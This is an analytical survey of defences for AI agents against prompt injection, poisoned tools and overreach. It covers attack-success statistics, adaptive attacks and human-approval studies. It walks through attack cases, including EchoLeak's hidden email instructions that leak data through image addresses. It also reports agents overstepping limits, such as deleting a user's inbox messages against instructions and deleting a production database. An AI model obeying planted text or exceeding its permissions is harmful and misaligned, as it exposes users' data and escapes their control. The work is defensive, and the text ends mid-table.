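
1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

The measured rate is close to the first forecast but far below the second. The table shows the same comparison for other tests. Its coding figures are for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons longer before acting.

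| Claude model and test | Attempts | Rate at one attempt | Forecast if independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that cases differ in difficulty. A simple model with two kinds of case reproduces the tool-use results. Suppose that 37% of cases never give way, while in the other 63% each attempt has a 7.5% chance:

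share broken after k attempts = 0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.075)^k]

This mixture of weaker and resistant cases gives attack success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Early attempts break many of the weaker cases, so more of the later attempts fall on cases that resist. Other mixtures could fit about as well, and the 37% of cases that remained unbroken may have resisted only the attacks used in this test.

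On this evidence, an attacker who keeps trying does not always succeed. Even in the coding test, where the attack tool could learn from up to 200 attempts, the attack failed in nine cases out of ten. But a low average success rate can hide cases where the defence is weak. An attacker who knows which tasks or goals are vulnerable can target them and succeed more often than the average suggests. A builder therefore needs results for each case, but most published results are only averages.

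The last two rows come from a newer test, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5. The gap for Opus 5 is also uncertain, because a rate rounded to 0.2% is compatible with forecasts from 2.2% to 3.7%. Other companies' models did worse on this test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both within 15 attempts.

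Most developers don't publish enough to repeat this calculation. Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat's comparison. OpenAI reported that its automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of indirect attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often people attack the agent, what the agent can reach and what other defences are in place.

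### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test set contains attacks that people wrote before they saw the defence. Developers can train a model on those attacks or similar ones, which improves its score without making it much better at resisting new attacks. Doing well on familiar examples is less useful in security than in most uses of machine learning, because an attacker can look at what the defence handles well and try something else.

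In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers and broke most of them in over 90% of cases, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. The best a developer can hope for is that people try very hard to break the defence and fail.

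NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also concluded from its own tests of agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive. Anthropic agrees, and its coding test used an adaptive attack tool, but the tool-use test behind the 63.0% figure used a collection of attacks that had worked against several models. That figure therefore shows what a persistent attacker can do in a hundred attempts with known methods, and an attacker who studied Opus 4.5 might do better.

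Tests also become less informative over time. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan's newer test replaced the old one because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. A near-perfect score may mean that the model is secure, or only that the test has become too easy.

The result of even an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill. In November 2025, Anthropic's attack tool never succeeded against Opus 4.5 controlling a screen with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per case. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that less than three months later, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases with the same number of attempts. The newer model may have been weaker in this setting, or the attacks may have improved, in which case the earlier result partly reflected the limits of the old attacks.

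### Do fixed rules hold up better?

The twelve broken defences relied on careful prompting, training, or models that detect attacks. None was a fixed set of rules for tool calls, so the results don't show that an adaptive attacker could break CaMeL, FIDES or Progent as easily.

Rules should do better against repeated attempts, because a rule that forbids the email assistant from sending mail to outside addresses blocks the thousandth attempt just as it blocked the first. Repetition helps an attacker only by giving them more chances to find a mistake in the policy. But if they find one, every attempt that exploits it will work until someone corrects the policy.

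In Progent, a language model drafts the policy and can propose changes while the agent works, so the rules are not entirely fixed. Xiang and colleagues argue that hostile text might lead the model that adjusts the policy to permit an attacker's action, because that model reads unrestricted tool results. Progent's developers tested attacks on this component with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

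In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated that kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. They used 160 AgentDojo cases from three settings and ran each three times. In the adaptive attack, the hostile text presented the forbidden action as a normal, already approved step to try to get the policy model to allow it. The table gives the attack success rates.

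| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. In banking, however, the adaptive attack succeeded in 8 of 216 trials, compared with 4 for the standard attack, although numbers this small could differ by chance. The workspace tasks can't show whether Progent blocks attacks, because the model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence.

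The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction sound harmless to the policy model also made it less forceful to the agent. Progent also lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent got less done.

The researchers call the result "one small-scale data point". They tested one defence on one weak model with a single attack template, and left out the travel tasks because the model took too long over them. They did not use a computer search to optimise the hostile text, or try an attack that used only actions the policy already allowed. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its products on this kind of defence. The result fits the view that rules are harder to beat than detectors, but a test with a more capable attacker could still overturn it.

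### Do layers fail together?

If every defence sometimes fails, the obvious response is to use several. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past all three is:

missed by layer 1 × share of those missed by layer 2 × share of those missed by layer 3

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. If the second and third layers each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 2.5% get through (10% × 50% × 50%). Even at 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an almost 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

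Few studies report enough to tell which case is closest to reality. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four layers of defence separately and then together in a system of six cooperating agents. The layers were signed messages between agents, screening of what each agent receives and sends, tool access limited by role, and detection of unusual communication.

The forecast in the next table assumes that the layers work independently. It multiplies the attack success rate without the added layers by the fraction of that rate that remained with each layer on its own. For attacks through tool results, for example, these fractions were 100%, 22%, 79% and 88%.

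| Route of attack | Without added layers | All four, forecast | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent | 28% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

For three of the routes, the layers did better together than they would have if they failed independently, so they seem to have covered some of each other's gaps. They did worse against attacks on the coordinating agent, which suggests that some attacks got past several layers for the same reason. These differences amount to only a few attacks in each category. The study's overall success rate of 4.2% also doesn't match the average across its categories, which is about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. The study used fixed attacks and old models, so the table is only a rough guide.

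The results for Meta's LlamaFirewall allow a similar check. If PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck failed independently, their separate results imply that 1.2% of attacks would get past both. The measured rate was 1.8%, so their failures overlapped somewhat, but the combination still let fewer attacks through than either layer alone.

Persistent attackers can reduce the benefit of safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling a screen, using extended thinking, with and without the extra safeguards in its products. The safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 14.2% to 9.1% for a single attempt, but within 200 attempts the rate was 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them. The rise is probably chance, since the percentages fit a test of 14 scenarios, but there is no sign that the safeguards stopped an attacker who kept trying. For Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, the safeguards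 halved the rate within 200 attempts, from 28.6% to 14.3%.

The quality of the added layer matters too. Anthropic reports that in its browser tests, an older set of safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Opus 5's perfect browser score also appears to depend on added safeguards, since Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% without them when the model used extended thinking.

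Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not stop their adaptive attacks, although they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated ones. Similar layers are likely to share weaknesses. If Alice's email presents the theft as a company procedure, it may mislead both the agent and a checker that reads the same text. A fixed rule about recipients doesn't depend on the email's text, so it should fail for different reasons, unless a model that has read the email can change the rule. A false account number could pass the agent, the checker and the rule if none of them has the correct number.

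A builder who wants layers that fail independently should therefore choose ones that use different information and don't rely on the same component. Three language models that read the same email are likely to be a poor choice, even if each scores well.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Narisetty and colleagues propose a common test for defences that control an agent's actions, such as Progent and CaMeL. Attackers would know the policy and try to get around it, including by forging the source of data or persuading the user to approve a harmful action. Researchers would measure the attack success rate, utility, the number of approval requests and the extra computation. If the success rate stayed near zero, there would be much stronger evidence for relying on fixed rules. If it rose as it did for the twelve earlier defences, the field would have overestimated its defences again.

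To decide the wider dispute, the same experiment would have to include the fallible defences and test them on equal terms:

1. An independent team takes one capable agent and one set of tasks, and protects the agent in turn with training, a checker model, fixed rules, and all three together.
2. Skilled people and automated tools attack each version, with full knowledge of the defence and the same budget.
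3. The team records the success rate for every case after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with utility.
4. It runs every successful attack against each layer separately, to find out which layers fail together.

If the rates for training and checkers kept climbing while the rate for fixed rules stayed near zero, builders would have strong reason to treat the fallible defences as a supplement. If all the rates levelled off low, it would be much harder to argue that a fallible defence only delays the attacker. The fourth step would show whether the layers' combined protection is closer to the 0.1% or the 10% of the earlier example.

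To show with 95% confidence that a defence fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases, a team would need to test it on about 3,000 independent cases without a single successful attack. AgentDojo has 629 cases, and many of them aren't independent because they share a task or an attacker's goal.

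## Should rules, models or people decide what an agent may do?

Even if fixed rules prove harder to bypass than models, somebody has to write them. When a task takes a turn that the rules don't cover, a model could decide what happens next, or the agent could stop and ask a person. Supporters of strict rules would sometimes rather let the task fail.

In a March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, argue that a general-purpose agent can't rely on rules alone because it often has to change its plans and policies partway through a task. They say a learned model has to make some of the resulting security decisions, but it should see only narrow, structured input. When the user's wishes are ambiguous, they say, a person has to decide.

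### When the plan has to change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests. The agent then discovers that the crash happens only in the live system and the evidence is in a log file the policy doesn't cover. Until the agent has read the log, it can't tell which other files it needs to read, change or run, so nobody could have listed those files in the initial policy.

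Small unexpected changes cause the same problem. If an agent with a fixed plan has to fetch sales data from a web address that the billing service has since retired, it will keep repeating a call that can't work. A builder could add branches to the plan for such errors, but Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible error. An attacker who controls the response to a call might also be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

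A fixed policy can be too strict for one task and too loose for another. CaMeL's payment rule in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user, so the agent can't pay a bill if the account details appear only in the invoice. But the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page could raise the payment.

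Developers' own instructions are also hard to turn into fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions. Its automated estimate was that the tool's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them. But when people checked a sample of these matches, only about 35% were correct, which would put the share nearer 6%. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the controls don't inspect.

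### AgentDyn's harder tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require replanning. They built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They designed every task to require replanning and to include a genuine instruction from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

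The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with no attacker present and the range of attack success rates across the three models. Like CaMeL, DRIFT plans from the user's request alone, but it lets a model judge whether to depart from the plan.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 11.9–37.8% |
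| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 0–1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8–3.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an agent that completes no tasks is hard to hijack. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to its fixed plan. Progent can update its policy, but with so many tools available it often assigned the wrong permissions, and by the later steps it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT kept more than half of the undefended agents' utility while stopping most attacks, which supports the case for letting a model approve changes. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how DRIFT's judge would handle attacks designed to fool it.

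CaMeL's score of zero may also exaggerate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study that reused the benchmark, left CaMeL out because it needs extensive policies written for each setting. *AutoDojo* also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified, so vague requests can't be the only reason for the failures. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise the agents kept stopping to ask. The scores therefore show how rules and models perform without human help. AgentDyn also isn't independent support for the NVIDIA-led paper, since Chaowei Xiao is an author of both.

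### Letting a model approve changes

If an agent can change its permissions in response to what it reads, an attacker can try to trigger the change. For example, an attacker could forge a log entry to mislead the debugging agent into looking for the cause of the crash in a folder of passwords. If a model decides whether to open that folder, security again depends on how well a model resists hostile text, which is the dependence that fixed rules were supposed to end. A bank or a hospital may prefer a blocked task to that risk.

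Xiang and colleagues accept this danger and criticise existing systems for it. In AgentArmor, for example, a model tracks how data flows through the agent, but it reads raw text from outside while doing so. Even DRIFT, which tries to remove hostile text first, might be misled by an attacker who steers the agent's earlier steps. Their remedy is to limit both what the deciding model sees and what it may decide:

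1. The agent repeats every instruction it intends to follow.
2. Ordinary software matches those words against the prompt to find out where each instruction came from.
3. In the strictest setting, the software blocks any instruction from an outside source. In a looser one, it asks the user.
4. If that would interrupt the user too often, a separate model judges the proposed change. It sees a structured record of the task and the change, but never the email or web page itself.

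In the case of Alice's email, the assistant would have to repeat the order to forward the bank statement. The software would trace the order to her message and block it. The strictest setting would also block a harmless request from Alice for a meeting agenda.

They also suggest having a model write a short program to check each piece of outside data. For example, if the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the correct table cell, so instructions elsewhere on the page would have no effect.

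The paper concedes that these proposals don't guarantee security. It compares the agent to a human assistant, who might fall for a clever phishing email but wouldn't obey an absurd order in a stranger's social media post. The proposals are meant to make easy attacks fail and other attacks require a lot of effort. The paper reports no experiments on them, so the case for them rests on its reasoning.

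A related test suggests that restricting a model's input doesn't make it reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label what each tool could do, such as spend money or delete something, using only the tool's name, description and input format. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave inconsistent action labels to five of them. The test set deliberately included hard cases, but there was no attacker. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

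### Risk budgets

Du and colleagues' RATION, the system that adds running totals to fixed rules, uses a model to set the policy before the agent reads anything from outside, and leaves every later decision to ordinary software. The model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and matches the request to a category of past tasks. That category supplies a list of permitted tools and the usual number of tool calls. The warning threshold is normally the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within.

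The idea of a risk budget comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. It proposed measuring the risk of each access, adding up the risks over time and comparing the total with a limit. An agent can change its plan freely while it stays within the budget, so this approach suits open-ended work better than a fixed sequence of steps does. RATION kept the attack success rate to 1.4% or less on benchmarks including AgentDyn, where Du and colleagues report that utility stayed high.

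But the budget doesn't remove the need for judgement. If the debugging agent needs a tool that similar tasks have never used, RATION blocks it. If a request fits no known category, RATION allows every tool. An attack can also get past RATION if it uses the usual tools about as often as usual and doesn't break a limit the user stated. Du and colleagues suggest that a product could refer blocked calls to the user.

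### What people see when they approve an action

A person has the final say only if the harness makes the agent wait for approval. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Pausing an agent for approval helps only if the person can judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not what it would do.

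*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

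They showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each person for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
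| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but it doubled the time per decision and raised participants' workload scores from about 27 to 43. Rearranging the facts had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were probably more alert than ordinary users, who rarely see an unsafe request.

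Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the prompt block actions by itself. With one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. When software has access to the user's limits and the source of each file, a person may not need to connect the two.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

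The same study suggests that a person adds little as a second check on the model. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16, based on their overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

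In a study by Yan, people who wrote rules in advance blocked less of an assistant's overreach than people who approved each action individually. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with a model that decided which actions to refer to them blocked 53.9%. Those who wrote their own rules blocked only about 40%, mostly because 81% of their rules were set to "ask" and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

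In the second group, the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and participants approved 46% of them. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Users sometimes want actions that go beyond their request, so they need to be able to approve them. This makes it hard for an approval system to distinguish careful approvals from careless ones.

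### Reviewing thousands of agents

Someone needs time to read every approval prompt, whatever it shows. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports from the Black Hat security conference that companies will soon run thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents each make 20 requests a day, and each request takes 33 seconds to review, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, the reviews would take about 183 hours a day, or the full-time work of 23 people. Those reviewers would probably tire, as Anthropic's testers did.

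People may be more useful if agents consult them less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting code they dislike rather than actions they consider unsafe, but they evidently read the plans. Xiang and colleagues suggest that agents ask for clarification and consent at the start. If a user wants a summary of "urgent" emails, for instance, even a perfect model can't determine what that user considers urgent without asking.

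Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Supervision still requires someone to watch, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and survey responses from software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. It recommends keeping an agent's limits in place when its plan changes, so that the limits don't depend on someone noticing the change.

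Products are also moving toward letting models decide what an agent may do. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. So a model makes most of these decisions unless the user chooses otherwise.

### Google's division of labour in Gemini

In November 2026, Google described how it divides these decisions in its Gemini assistant, which can now browse websites, run code and work with a user's files. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks why last month's electricity bill was so high. To answer, Gemini has to read old bills in the user's email, open the power company's website and run scripts to compare the figures.

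| Part of the task | Who or what decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Running code and browsing | A fixed boundary | The work takes place in a microVM |
| Reading emails, files and web pages | Models | Classifiers look for planted instructions before the text reaches the planning model, which has checks of its own |
| Opening links and sending data to them | Fixed rules | Software limits which addresses Gemini can contact |
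| Running commands and editing files | Rules, then a model | Routine operations pass quickly; a model judges unclear or risky ones |
| Acting on websites and in other apps | A model, then the user | The model pauses high-impact actions until the user confirms them |
| Signing in | The user | Gemini hands over the browser |

Suppose a fake promotional email tells Gemini to send private details to an outside link. If the classifiers miss the instruction and the planning model obeys it, fixed rules on links can still block the request. Google says it has fixed rules for cases like this, because no detector catches every injection.

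For commands, a model called the safety judge compares the proposed action with the user's request and the session history. It can block the action, suggest a safer approach or ask the user. This lets the agent adapt when a step fails, as Xiang and colleagues want. But they would keep raw outside text away from the judge, and Google doesn't say whether the session history includes text from emails and web pages.

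Google lets Gemini do routine research on websites and in connected apps without confirmation, but requires users to confirm actions with real consequences, even on sites they have told Gemini to "always allow". This should reduce approval fatigue. However, a model decides which actions need confirmation, so users aren't asked to confirm a serious action if the model wrongly treats it as routine. Google says its security teams tested the whole system by planting hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages, but it gives no failure rates for any layer or for the layers combined.

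## Which threats each approach covers

Google protects different parts of Gemini's work with different defences. People often argue for one defence over another without noticing that they have different threats in mind. Someone worried about a malicious instruction hidden in an email wants a model that ignores it or a rule that blocks the resulting action. Neither helps much against a stolen API key, because the thief can use the key without going through the agent.

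Syed and colleagues warn that results for defences at different layers aren't directly comparable. Jing and colleagues sort attacks by the boundary that fails first, which helps identify the most relevant defences. Sorting threats by where the harm starts serves the same purpose.

### Six threats

| Threat | Where the harm starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | An outsider's text in something the agent reads | Alice's email tells the assistant to forward a bank statement |
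| Poisoned tools or skills | A component that the user or builder installed | A mail add-on tells the assistant to copy every message to the add-on's publisher |
| Stolen credentials | A thief with a working key or token | Someone finds the assistant's token in a log and reads the mailbox directly |
| Malicious user | A person with a genuine account who wants more than it permits | An employee asks the company's assistant to open a manager's mailbox |
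| Overreaching agent | A decision by the agent that nobody asked for | The assistant sends a reply when the user wanted a draft |
| False or leaked text | A system that only answers questions | A chatbot invents a refund policy or reveals confidential text from its prompt |

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

Overreach can be as destructive as an attack. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. One incident can also involve several threats, as when OpenAI's overreaching agents used credentials they had found to get into Hugging Face.

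### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers employees' questions using the mail and documents they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's hidden instructions. It then put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

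EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix it. Microsoft attempted a repair in April, then found related problems in May.

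Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past three existing defences:

- A classifier that looks for planted instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request to a person.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise one way of writing them.
- A browser rule that limits where images can come from allowed a Microsoft service that would itself fetch outside addresses.

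The link filter and the browser rule were fixed rules, and each missed a route its designers had overlooked.

The next table estimates what each approach could have done.

| Approach | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limited | A more resistant model would have been less likely to obey, although the order looked like normal office work |
| Checker model | Limited | Microsoft's classifier missed the email, but a check on the answer might have caught the strange image address |
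| Fixed rules | Prevented, if complete | A ban on outside images, with no exceptions that forward requests, doesn't depend on how the email is worded |
| Sandbox | No effect | The data left through the employee's own software, outside any sandbox around Copilot |
| Identity | Limited | Copilot had valid access, but access to fewer files would have left less to steal |
| Monitoring | Revealed | A log could show the odd request, but only after the data had gone |

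A policy that covered only tool calls would have missed the theft, because Copilot couldn't send email by itself and the data left when the employee's software displayed the answer. To catch it, the policy would also have had to treat displaying an answer as a way to send data out.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a more basic remedy. Copilot would not read email from unknown outsiders when answering questions about internal projects. They say EchoLeak would then fail "by design". Yet their table of defences rates this kind of separation as failing to stop the final leak, even though Copilot would never have read the hostile instructions. They based the table on published material and didn't run the attack, so its ratings are untested. According to Aim, organisations could already tell Copilot to ignore outside email, but an employee who works with customers may need Copilot to read it.

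Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process". He told Goldman that the long-term fix could be a model that better separates the two kinds of data, or mandatory controls in the application around the model. Aim has a commercial interest in the second option because it sells such controls.

The ShadowLeak attack exploited a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which could browse the web and read a user's Gmail. The agent sent the user's data out from OpenAI's servers, so a sandbox around the agent would have covered the connection, but the agent needed web access to do its job. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have recorded nothing, in which case only the provider's logs could reveal the theft. OpenAI fixed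 the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that it had victims.

### Exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can control the command line, files, email, calendar and browser, and it became popular soon after its launch in November 2025. TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis* reports that researchers scanned installations connected to the internet and found exposed administration pages, as well as leaked API keys, OAuth tokens and unencrypted chat histories. These findings show that theft was possible but don't establish that any occurred.

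An intruder who gains control through an administration page may be able to give the agent orders as if they came from its owner, without having to trick the model. Training would do little to prevent this, because it teaches a model to follow its user. A checker that compares actions with the user's request has the same problem, although it might still block an obviously destructive command. Fixed rules could limit what the agent does for the intruder, but only if the intruder can't change them from the same page.

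None of these defences applies once someone has copied a token and uses it directly with the mail service. Identity controls would have helped most. A secure login on the administration page would have kept strangers out, and a thief could not have used a token tied to a key that only the agent holds. However, many services accept fixed API keys, which lack this protection.

TechTarget says OpenClaw ran with high privileges and had no sandbox by default. A virtual machine would have limited what an intruder could do to the rest of the computer, but the intruder could still have reached the connected email account. Monitoring could reveal a login or token from an unfamiliar place, but probably nobody is watching for that on a home computer. The owner could also have kept the administration page off the public internet, a basic precaution that is not specific to AI.

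### The malicious tools in Ox Security's report

In the first two cases, attackers exploit a component that its makers meant to be safe. A poisoned tool or skill, by contrast, is itself hostile, and the user installs it. Ox Security studied this threat in its November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October. They came from npm and PyPI, which distribute ordinary code packages, and from collections of agent skills and MCP servers, which offer tools to agents.

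| Share of flagged items containing | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or loading | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

More skills contained instructions to send data out than contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, so Ox can't have counted every such instruction as an injection. Some skills may have contained open requests for the data.

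Ox sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about this threat. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged, and the percentages can't show how common malicious ones are. Snyk, another security company, examined about 4,000 skills and found at least one critical problem in 534 of them all (13.4%) and a flaw of any severity in 1,467 (36.82%). But these figures include careless mistakes, such as leaving a password in the text, so they don't show how common malicious skills are either.

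The six approaches would have worked as follows:

- **Training** might have limited the harm by making a model refuse an order to upload passwords. But the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it, and a model trained to respect its user may do so. Training has no effect on hostile code.
- **A checker** could have caught some components before installation and some harmful actions later. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a scanner that combines language-model judges with fixed rules to look for eight kinds of problem. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025) built 114 malicious MCP servers for research and argues that existing defences do less well when an attack is new or spread over several components.
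- **Fixed rules** could have blocked transfers to unapproved addresses. They wouldn't stop a tool from misusing data that the user allowed it to receive.
- **A sandbox** could have contained code on the user's machine. According to Ox, however, 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where the user's sandbox has no effect.
- **Identity controls** could have given each tool a narrow credential. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and a known publisher can still be dishonest.
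- **Monitoring** could have revealed unexpected transfers from the user's machine. Watching for changes between versions would often fail, because 82% of the malicious components were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

Another possible safeguard is to review components before anyone installs them. In an earlier test reported by Ox Security, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, while GitHub's registry blocked it. None of the six approaches requires this review, although a checker can help with it.

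### How the six approaches compare

The following table is the author's own judgement, not a published or tested rating. "Prevents" means a correctly configured defence stops the typical form of the threat, whatever the model outputs. "Limits" means the defence makes the harm less likely or smaller. "Reveals" means the defence mainly helps people discover the harm.

| Threat | Training | Checker model | Fixed rules | Sandbox | Identity | Monitoring |
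|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
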